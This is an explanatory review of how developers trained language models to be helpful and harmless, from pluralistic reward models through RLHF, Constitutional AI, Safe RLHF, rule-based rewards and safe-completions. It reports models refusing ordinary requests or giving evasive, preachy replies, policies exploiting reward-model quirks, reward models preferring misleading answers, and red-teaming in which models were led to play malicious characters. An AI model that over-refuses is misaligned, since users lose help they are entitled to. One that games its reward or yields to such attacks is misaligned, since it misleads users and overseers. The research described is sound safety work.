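Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead train a small set of reward models whose preferences split in the same proportions as the labellers'. In the 60–40 case, three out of five would favour A and two would favour B. Each reward model is used to train a separate policy, and a developer can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random each time. The set can be small. If the reward models copied the preferences of 25 randomly chosen people, the average squared error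 in the predicted share would be at most 1/(4 × 25), or 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points or less. In experiments, the sets matched the labellers' splits better than any single reward model could. But the method relies on the proportion of people who prefer each answer, so it needs several people to label each comparison, and it still ignores how strongly a minority feels.

Personalised rewards go further by fitting each user. Some methods borrow ideal-point models from political science, which place people and options in the same space and assume people prefer whatever lies nearest to them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that datasets often lack the information needed to handle different types of people well, such as who gave each label. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to do without it by learning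 from anonymous feedback and then adapting to individual users. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets small because they fear extreme personalisation would create echo chambers and deepen polarisation.

Most of these methods still ignore how much people care. *MixDPO* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that all preferences are equally strong, and builds differences in strength into training. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose measuring strength by how long people take to choose. They use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence, picking A if the total reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. The total drifts at a speed v, the difference in value between the two answers. The chance of picking A is σ(2bv), the Bradley–Terry formula again, but a larger difference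 also makes the decision faster. In the 60–40 case, A's supporters would hesitate and B's would answer quickly, so a suitably weighted average would put B ahead.

Echenique and colleagues prove that their estimate, which uses response times as well as choices, converges on the true average preference even if each anonymous labeller makes only one choice. It also worked on simulated data and on a dataset of people's choices between payments at different times, where estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data was used. Nobody has yet shown that it works for long chatbot answers. Much of a labeller's response time is spent reading those, and a labeller who rushes would appear to have a strong preference. The method also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, and it requires response times, which the standard datasets for training language models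 do not record.

Even a perfect measure of how strongly people hold their preferences would leave a moral choice about how to weigh them. Maximising the average can still leave a few people much worse off. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* connects this to the old dispute between maximising total welfare and protecting those who would lose most. OpenAI had already suggested in 2022 that it may be wrong to train models on the average labeller's preferences, and that a minority's preferences should count for more when a text particularly affects that minority.

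*Position* (2026), an essay on AI and human aspirations, accepts the case against a single average but objects to treating preferences as the foundation at all. It calls for a floor of objective standards that no preference can override, and concedes that this would rule out many preferences people actually have, presumably including the would-be shoplifter's. But people disagree about where the floor should be, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system whose trade-offs everyone would endorse.

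## Harmlessness from human labels, 2022

InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions because its labellers had put helpfulness first. In 2022 Anthropic and DeepMind used human labels to train models to be harmless as well. Both teams had to decide what labellers should count as harm, and Anthropic found that a model can easily become harmless by being unhelpful.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

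Anthropic began by defining an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for details it needs and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. An honest one gives accurate information, is correct about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not overstate its abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory text, declines to assist with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. The team chose these words partly because they are easy to remember, and acknowledged that all three are somewhat subjective.

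The three also overlap. If failing to help someone counts as harming them, and being harmed is never in anyone's interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same requirement. Askell and colleagues kept them separate because in practice it is easier to distinguish active harm from a failure to help. On this view, conflicts involving a single user are only apparent, since an honest remark can hurt someone's feelings and still be in their interest. Real conflicts arise between people. If a user wants help building a weapon to use on others, no reply can serve everyone, so a developer has to decide whom the model should avoid harming.

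Their first method used a prompt instead of comparisons. Two researchers wrote the 4,600-word prompt, which consists of 14 invented conversations with a polite, competent assistant. A language model that reads it first tends to continue in the same manner. To avoid supplying the prompt every time, the team trained a model without it to match the next-token probabilities of a model with it, by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions, a technique they call context distillation. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour.

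The researchers expected prompting to have limits, because it may only teach a model to imitate. A model imitating an honest assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it can't. Learning from comparisons looked more promising. In Askell and colleagues' experiments, it clearly beat imitation on tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarising, but made little difference on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as writing code that passes a test.

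### Choosing the better reply or the worse one

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by having labellers chat with a model. At each turn, the labellers saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there.

The team kept the two goals separate. In helpfulness conversations, labellers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, and picked the more harmful reply. For these conversations, the reward model learned to score the less harmful reply higher.

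Almost all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters, in three rounds:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing only the replies a reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

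OpenAI had given its labellers detailed instructions, but Bai and colleagues mostly let theirs decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They reviewed the 20 or so labellers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were varied and well written, guessing that they would also judge well. They did not select labellers for agreeing with the researchers.

Researchers and labellers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons in a sample of about 320, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation work. Bai and colleagues hoped that a larger and more varied dataset would make up for the noise. There is some sign that it did, since their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. Training on thousands of comparisons probably averages out individual mistakes.

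It does not remove errors that many labellers share. Labellers rarely checked facts, so they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, even though the instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

Leaving the definitions to labellers also did not settle who should make them. Bai and colleagues did not think researchers alone should decide how deployed models behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a public dataset of comparisons.

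### Two goals in conflict

To measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, the team trained reward models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data in steps of ten percentage points. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other.

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons learns to score full answers above refusals. When it compares two replies to a dangerous request, it therefore favours the one that complies, which is the one red-teamers picked as more harmful. Because this mistake is consistent, it can make the model less accurate than random guessing, which is right half the time. A reward model trained only on red-team comparisons makes the opposite mistake and favours an evasive reply to an ordinary question.

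Training on both kinds largely fixed this. The researchers suggest that the reward model learns to recognise what kind of request it is looking at and then scores the replies by the matching standard. Larger models managed this better. In one test the team multiplied the red-team part of the loss by a weight λ:

loss = loss on helpfulness + λ × loss on harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

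The conflict is unusual. When the team added OpenAI's comparisons of summaries to the training data, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

The policies still showed some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When labellers judged only helpfulness, they preferred a policy trained only to be helpful over one trained on both goals. The helpful-only policy was also far easier to red-team, while the one trained on both was much less harmful and still very helpful.

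### Why the model learned to refuse badly

Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, they recommended therapy. Bai and colleagues traced this to the way they had collected the red-team data.

A model can get a very good harmlessness score by writing "I can't answer that." To do this it only has to recognise a harmful request, which is much easier to learn than giving good advice. The policy's harmlessness scores soon reached the top of the range found in the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise, so training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

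Labelling more red-team conversations in the same way would not have helped much. Red-teamers always picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so in later turns the model was already behaving badly. The comparisons contained plenty of evidence about what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the person out of it. The researchers nicknamed a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator".

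The researchers collected the data this way because following the worst reply let them explore how badly the model could behave. In early trials that asked for the better reply instead, labellers sometimes got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also choose the least harmful response.

The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They advised others to have labellers pick the best reply. Anthropic's next method, Constitutional AI, instead took its harmlessness labels from a model guided by written principles.

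Bai and colleagues also tested a way to recognise harmful requests without any red-team data. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, and measured how far each prompt's activations were from those of ordinary requests for help. Given one harmful prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best version placed the harmful one further away about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples to learn from, this rose to 94%. A filter like this can block a request, but it also flags harmless requests that are unusual, and it cannot write a good reply to either kind.

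### Small models lost ability and large ones gained

InstructGPT's developers had found an alignment tax in their largest model, but Bai and colleagues found one mainly in small models. They evaluated models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters on seven standard tests, including general knowledge, science questions and story completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the small models' average scores and raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, the large models did about as well as they had before this training.

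When given no worked examples, the large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They improved on HellaSwag, where InstructGPT had got worse until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its training, which Anthropic did not need to do. The two projects differed in their models, prompts and labels, so it is hard to say what made the difference. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons involved replies from its 52-billion-parameter model, which may have made the training less suitable for small models. Researchers who had studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones.

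Training on conversations also improved large models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code, even though the comparisons contained hardly any code. The gain was modest, and giving the original code model a well-written prompt worked slightly better.

Labellers preferred the final model's replies over those of hired professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because many of the writers' questions were easy.

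### Testing the reward model on a second half of the data

Checking for over-optimisation with new human judgements is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues devised a cheaper test:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves and train a reward model on each.
2. Train a policy to score well on the first reward model.
3. Score the policy's replies with the second reward model, which played no part in its training.

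The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model scored the policy higher than the second did. By then the policy was partly exploiting quirks of the first reward model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than small ones.

The test can miss errors because both halves come from the same labellers, so the two reward models may share those labellers' blind spots. One such blind spot concerned honesty. On a separate set of test comparisons, the largest reward model chose correctly 86% of the time but was confidently wrong on three, each time favouring a polished, misleading answer over an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the favoured reply, about US presidential elections, gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win.

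### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

The same experiments turned up a regularity. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy π and its starting point π₀:

gain in reward ≈ constant × √D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

For example, suppose the starting model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B.

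| Probability of A | Gain in expected reward | KL divergence | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.61 |

Expected reward changes in direct proportion to the probabilities. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two models are identical, so it has no slope there and grows with the square of a small change. Doubling the gain in reward from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. Plotting reward against the square root of the divergence gives a nearly straight line, which begins to bend as the changes get larger.

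The researchers inferred that most of RLHF happens while the policy is fairly close to where it began. They also noticed that the lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a developer might forecast a large model's reward by training a small one. More speculatively, they suggested that along the straight part of the line, training could be selecting among things the model already does, and that a departure from the line might reveal new behaviour. They called these ideas conjectures.

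Their KL penalty contributed little to the pattern. They set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty normally subtracted less than 0.1 points of reward. They thought it might be unnecessary.

### New labels every week

Bai and colleagues' reward model was least reliable on high-scoring replies, so they updated their models weekly to collect more of these replies for training. They trained the best policy they could, had labellers compare its replies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy from scratch. They also gave labellers several versions of the policy at once to keep the replies varied.

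This was a slower form of the remedy that had worked on Atari games. To check that the gain did not come simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained one policy using 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another using the same number drawn equally from all three rounds. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy's replies.

Better replies are also harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of labellers' choices in the first round, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. It still overestimated how much the policy had improved. Much of that error arose because the team computed the prediction on conversations begun by older models, while labellers judged whole conversations with the new ones.

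### Does a larger model resist attack better?

Anthropic then examined the red-teaming itself in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The team collected 38,961 attacks by 324 US labellers, who did not know which model they were talking to. The models were of four types and three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters). The team used a reward model to score each attack by the most harmful reply it produced.

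| Type of model | Harmlessness as size increased |
|---|---|
| Plain model, with one example conversation | No clear change |
| Model prompted with 14 example conversations | No clear change |
| Prompted model showing the 2 least harmful of 16 replies | No clear change, but high at every size |
| RLHF | Improved |

The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because prompting had looked effective on fixed lists of test questions, which are an easier test than a person who can adapt to each reply.

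Selecting one reply from 16 gave the strongest protection, although the researchers had the impression that these models stayed harmless by being evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model matched their harmlessness score. It also takes less compute to run, since it writes one reply instead of 16.

The improvement with size is less certain than it appears from the table. RLHF had trained the policy to raise the same score that the team used to measure harmlessness. Each policy also learned from a reward model of its own size, so the largest policy had the best reward model. Labellers also rated whether their own attacks had succeeded. These ratings are more independent evidence, and they showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

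The ratings have problems too, because people disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same five-point scale as the attackers. Agreement among all four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the scale to success or failure. Some attacks asked for technical instructions, and a labeller without the relevant expertise cannot tell whether the reply would work.

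No type of model was fully safe. Overall, labellers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Attacks seeking help with non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying or cheating, succeeded more often than the other common kinds, perhaps because they are subtler. The researchers also found a weakness that did not appear in the labellers' data. Because the RLHF model had been trained to be helpful, it would play a malicious character when asked and produce offensive text.

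### Breaking harm into rules

When people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, asking them a narrower question may help. DeepMind tried this with Sparrow, a chatbot that looks up information to answer questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes 23 plain-language rules for the chatbot. Labellers judged replies against each rule separately instead of judging harm in general. The researchers found that this made the judgements more targeted and training on them more efficient.

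DeepMind trained Sparrow using two kinds of model to score its replies. Reward models, as in earlier systems, learned from human comparisons to predict which reply people would prefer. A separate rule model took a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimated whether the chatbot had broken that rule. DeepMind trained it on conversations in which labellers tried to get the chatbot to break its rules. With separate models, a single score no longer has to cover both helpfulness and every kind of harm. Developers can also see which rule a chatbot is breaking, which they cannot tell from a low score for general harmlessness.

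People who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original chatbot, according to DeepMind (2022). On factual questions, labellers judged 78% of Sparrow's answers to be both plausible and supported by the evidence it supplied. Such answers could still be false, since the evidence itself could be wrong.

Sparrow followed only some rules better than the original model did, and training amplified some of its social biases. Labels of this kind are poorly suited to catching bias because a labeller judges one conversation at a time, and a model can treat groups of people differently on average without breaking a rule in any single reply.

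## Harmlessness from written principles and explicit limits, from late 2022

Training on human labels had made Anthropic's models more harmless partly by making them evasive. The labels were also hard to inspect, because nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out the goal behind them. From late 2022, developers began writing the goal down. Some had a model apply written principles in place of human labellers. Others scored harm separately and set a limit on it, or built specific rules into the reward.

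### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Anthropic without human labels for harmfulness. People supplied a short list of principles, which the team called a constitution, and a few worked examples. They still compared responses for helpfulness.

The method starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. This model produces data for supervised fine-tuning:

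1. The model answers a prompt that someone designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. Software picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer accordingly, for example by listing anything dangerous or illegal in it.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove these faults.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made four revisions.
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

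One prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, much like one InstructGPT had answered with advice. The helpful model suggested going at a busy time and taking small items. Its first revision advised against theft and mentioned food banks. The next critique described this answer as perfect, and a later one flagged talk of the law as possibly too intense for young children, although the prompt didn't mention any. Critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

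The second stage is RLHF with AI feedback on harmlessness. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each provocative prompt. A separate feedback model receives both answers and a principle, such as preferring what a wise and polite person would say, and outputs the probability that each answer fits the principle better. A reward model then learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual.

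The reward model learned from the feedback model's probabilities instead of just its choices. If the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 80%, the loss is

loss = −0.8 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.2 log σ(r_B − r_A)

If the label gives A an 80% probability of being better, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, above B. If the label said only that A was better, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Training on probabilities worked much better than training on labels of that kind. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the team restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the best-fitting gap to about 0.41. Without the restriction, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

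At a given level of helpfulness, labellers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The new models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections. But too much training made them preachy, and they became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

This comparison did not isolate the effect of replacing people with a model. Bai and colleagues told the labellers who tested the models to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human comparisons used to train the rival model were made before that instruction existed and probably rewarded evasiveness. Part of the improvement may have come from better instructions, which human labellers could also have followed.

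### AI labels against human labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for replacing human judgements with a model's. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared it more directly with RLHF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model on comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, using either the original human labels or labels from a large PaLM 2. People then judged the results.

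| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label did no better than human labels alone.

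The AI labels matched the human ones at most 78% of the time for summaries, 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. The figure for summaries is similar to the 73–77% rate at which people agree with one another, but the two aren't directly comparable because Lee and colleagues tested the AI only on summaries where the human labeller had been confident, which are easier to judge. On harmlessness, the AI disagreed with the human labels more than a quarter of the time, yet training on its labels produced the more harmless policy. Agreement with existing labels is therefore an imperfect test of a judge, especially when those labels are flawed.

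AI judges also have faults that people may not share. Their choices can depend on which answer comes first, particularly in small models, so Lee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The smallest PaLM 2 matched human choices on only 63% of summaries. Even so, a policy trained on labels from a model of its own size beat the SFT model 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. In this version, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating, weighted by the probability the model gives to each number. People preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from the version with a reward model and a judge of the same size. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on early answers becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

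### Two reward models in Llama 2

Anthropic had found that a large reward model could learn helpfulness and harmlessness together. Meta instead trained a separate reward model for each goal, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes, because it expected this to make each model's task easier.

Meta collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons, with different instructions for helpfulness and safety. Labellers also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The table gives the accuracy of both reward models on all pairs and on pairs where the labeller called one answer "significantly better".

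| Reward model | Safety, clear cases | Safety, all | Helpfulness, clear cases | Helpfulness, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness | 89.9% | 62.8% | 80.7% | 63.2% |

Each model did better on its own subject, but the helpfulness model was nearly as good as the safety model at judging safety. One reason may be that Meta had included safety comparisons in the helpfulness model's training data.

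Reinforcement learning still needs a single number, so Meta used the safety score if the prompt had been tagged as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers, so the tags on risky prompts mattered a great deal. Because the rule never combines the two scores, a very helpful answer cannot make up for a low safety score.

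### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harmlessness as a limit to stay within. Labellers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Labellers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this way of labelling, had found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label.

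The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Bradley–Terry scores normally have no fixed zero, so Dai and colleagues set one by adding a loss term that uses the safety labels to push the cost above 0 for unsafe answers and below 0 for safe ones. This is equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly 0.

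Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E(r(x, y)) subject to E(c(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

where r is the reward, c is the cost, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. A standard technique for such problems replaces the limit with a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The policy maximises r − λc, while software raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to images, uses the same alternating procedure.

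Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Their scores are 3 − 2λ and 1 + λ:

| λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training favours the harmful answer until λ reaches 2/3 and the safe one after that.

However, the limit applies only to the average cost. If d is 0 and the policy gives A with probability p, the average cost is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which meets the limit for any p up to one third. Since A has the higher reward, the best permitted policy gives the harmful answer a third of the time. Setting d to 1 would rule A out. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to meet the limit, but settled for an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter condition.

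"Safe RLHF" started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and used three rounds of labelling and training, with new attacks by researchers added from the second round on. The share of answers to the test prompts that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and labellers rated the final model as much more helpful than the original. But the starting model was easy to improve, some of the test prompts came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts, and the experiments covered single questions rather than conversations.

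To test whether the adjustable penalty weight mattered, the team trained other models with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless proposes a fixed penalty.

### Rules in the reward

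A separate score for harm still leaves open what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argued that principles like "choose the response that is less harmful" give an AI judge too much discretion. OpenAI wanted control over details, such as whether a refusal included a short apology and avoided criticising the user.

Human labels had caused trouble here too. When labellers ranked replies to people asking about self-harm, some favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. In the team's first training run on human safety data, the model refused every test request it should have answered, a mistake researchers call over-refusal. The data contained too few examples of bad refusals to teach the model to avoid them.

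DeepMind's Sparrow had also broken harm into rules, but it relied on people to label violations. Mu and colleagues had a language model answer narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it apologises, refuses or sounds judgmental. The total reward is

R = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where r comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is mainly the probability that a statement about the reply is true, and each w is a weight. The weights are chosen so that a better reply scores at least 1 point above a worse one. For a better reply a and a worse reply b, the loss is

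max(0, 1 + R_b − R_a)

Take a request that the model should refuse, and suppose the weights are +1 for refusing, −1 for being judgmental and −2 for complying:

| Reply | Helpfulness reward | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | +1 − 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The order is right, but the judgmental refusal scores only 0.5 above the harmful answer, so the loss for that pair is 0.5. Changing the weight for complying to −2.5 brings that loss to zero. Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

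Researchers labelled just 518 replies to tune the questions. The largest judge answered the questions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, so the method depends on a capable judge. In the main test, members of the team who did not know which model had written each reply checked for both kinds of error:

| Training | Replies with disallowed content | Safe requests refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
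| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the rates at which a model avoids dangerous answers and needless refusals, weighting them equally. By this measure, the model trained on helpfulness alone, with no safety training, beats the one trained on human safety labels, which shows how much the ranking depends on the weight given to refusals. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot users, OpenAI's moderation model found no disallowed content in 99.0% of replies from the model trained on human labels, 95.9% from the one trained with rules and 73.7% from the one trained on helpfulness alone. Human labels therefore still gave the safest model, which a developer might reasonably prefer if they consider one dangerous answer much worse than one needless refusal.

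XSTest, a public test of over-refusal, uses safe questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. The model trained on human labels refused 4.5% of the relevant questions, and the one trained with rules refused 0.5%.

### Teaching a model the rules

In Constitutional AI and in rule-based rewards, a judge applies the principles and the policy learns from the resulting scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the policy the text of the rules. The method is meant for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and OpenAI used it for o1 and o3.

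To make the training examples, software adds the relevant safety rules to a prompt, with an instruction to consult them. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a judge model with access to the rules discards unsafe examples. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the original prompt without the rules, so the model learns to recall them and reason about how they apply. This resembles Anthropic's context distillation, except that the model also learns the reasoning. Reinforcement learning follows.

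*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this as the first method to align reasoning models with selected examples of reasoning, and reports that it outperformed earlier methods. The survey also covers later work in which simple reasoning made models about as safe, so the benefit may not require long deliberation.

OpenAI's models still learned either to answer or to refuse, based largely on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. When they asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, it answered fully if the prompt read like an engineering problem and refused if the wording sounded more suspicious.

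Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

| Answer to a risky request | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Detailed answer that breaks a rule slightly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
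| Safe overview with other sources of help | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

These scores are invented, but they show why multiplying helpfulness by safety discourages both dangerous answers and bare refusals. Under Safe RLHF, a large enough reward can outweigh a cost at any fixed weight. Here, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI changed its rules to match, so that a model could describe common methods of car theft in general terms but not give detailed instructions. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm.

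Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one to refuse and one with the new reward. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's rules:

| Models compared | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matching models, new reward vs refusal | 90% vs 87% | 53% vs 30% |
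| GPT-5 vs o3 | 90% vs 85% | 56% vs 32% |

The remaining comparisons of helpfulness were ties. The results from the matching models are better evidence about the method, and they show a large gain in helpfulness with little change in safety. In automatic grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model trained to add useful suggestions was bound to score higher. The new method was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its failures were generally less severe.

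*ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests a model should refuse, but adjusts the model while it writes to steer its refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Limits for each prompt and prices set after training

A model can meet an average limit while still failing on rare or difficult prompts, so *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) sets limits for every training prompt. The probability of a refusal must stay above one threshold for each unsafe prompt and below another for each safe prompt, so over-refusal also counts as a violation. Each prompt has its own multiplier, which grows if the model keeps breaking that prompt's limit.

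Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because a prompt has the wrong label. The method can therefore relax a limit for an individual prompt, at a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. In experiments on small language models, this reduced the worst violations and largely preserved performance. The limits cover only the training prompts, so they do not guarantee safe behaviour on new ones.

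In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) kept the average limit without retraining the policy. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^((r − λc)/β). If the model is initially equally likely to give answers A and B from the earlier example, and β is 1, the odds of A become e^(2 − 3λ) to 1. An average cost of 0 requires odds of 1 to 2, so λ must be about 0.90. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so software can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range.

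The team estimates λ from a small set of prompts and sample answers. When a user asks a question, the unchanged model writes several answers and software picks the one with the highest r − λc. The results were close to those of methods that retrain the model. This approach makes a limit easy to change, but each reply takes more computing, and λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from those in the sample.

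### Readable principles and fallible judges

Sixteen principles are much easier to examine than 182,831 comparisons. An outsider can object to a principle, and a developer can change it without paying people to relabel the data. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and released the February 2025 version into the public domain. But the rules that Yuan and colleagues used to judge safety were internal, so outsiders could not check all the standards behind GPT-5's training.

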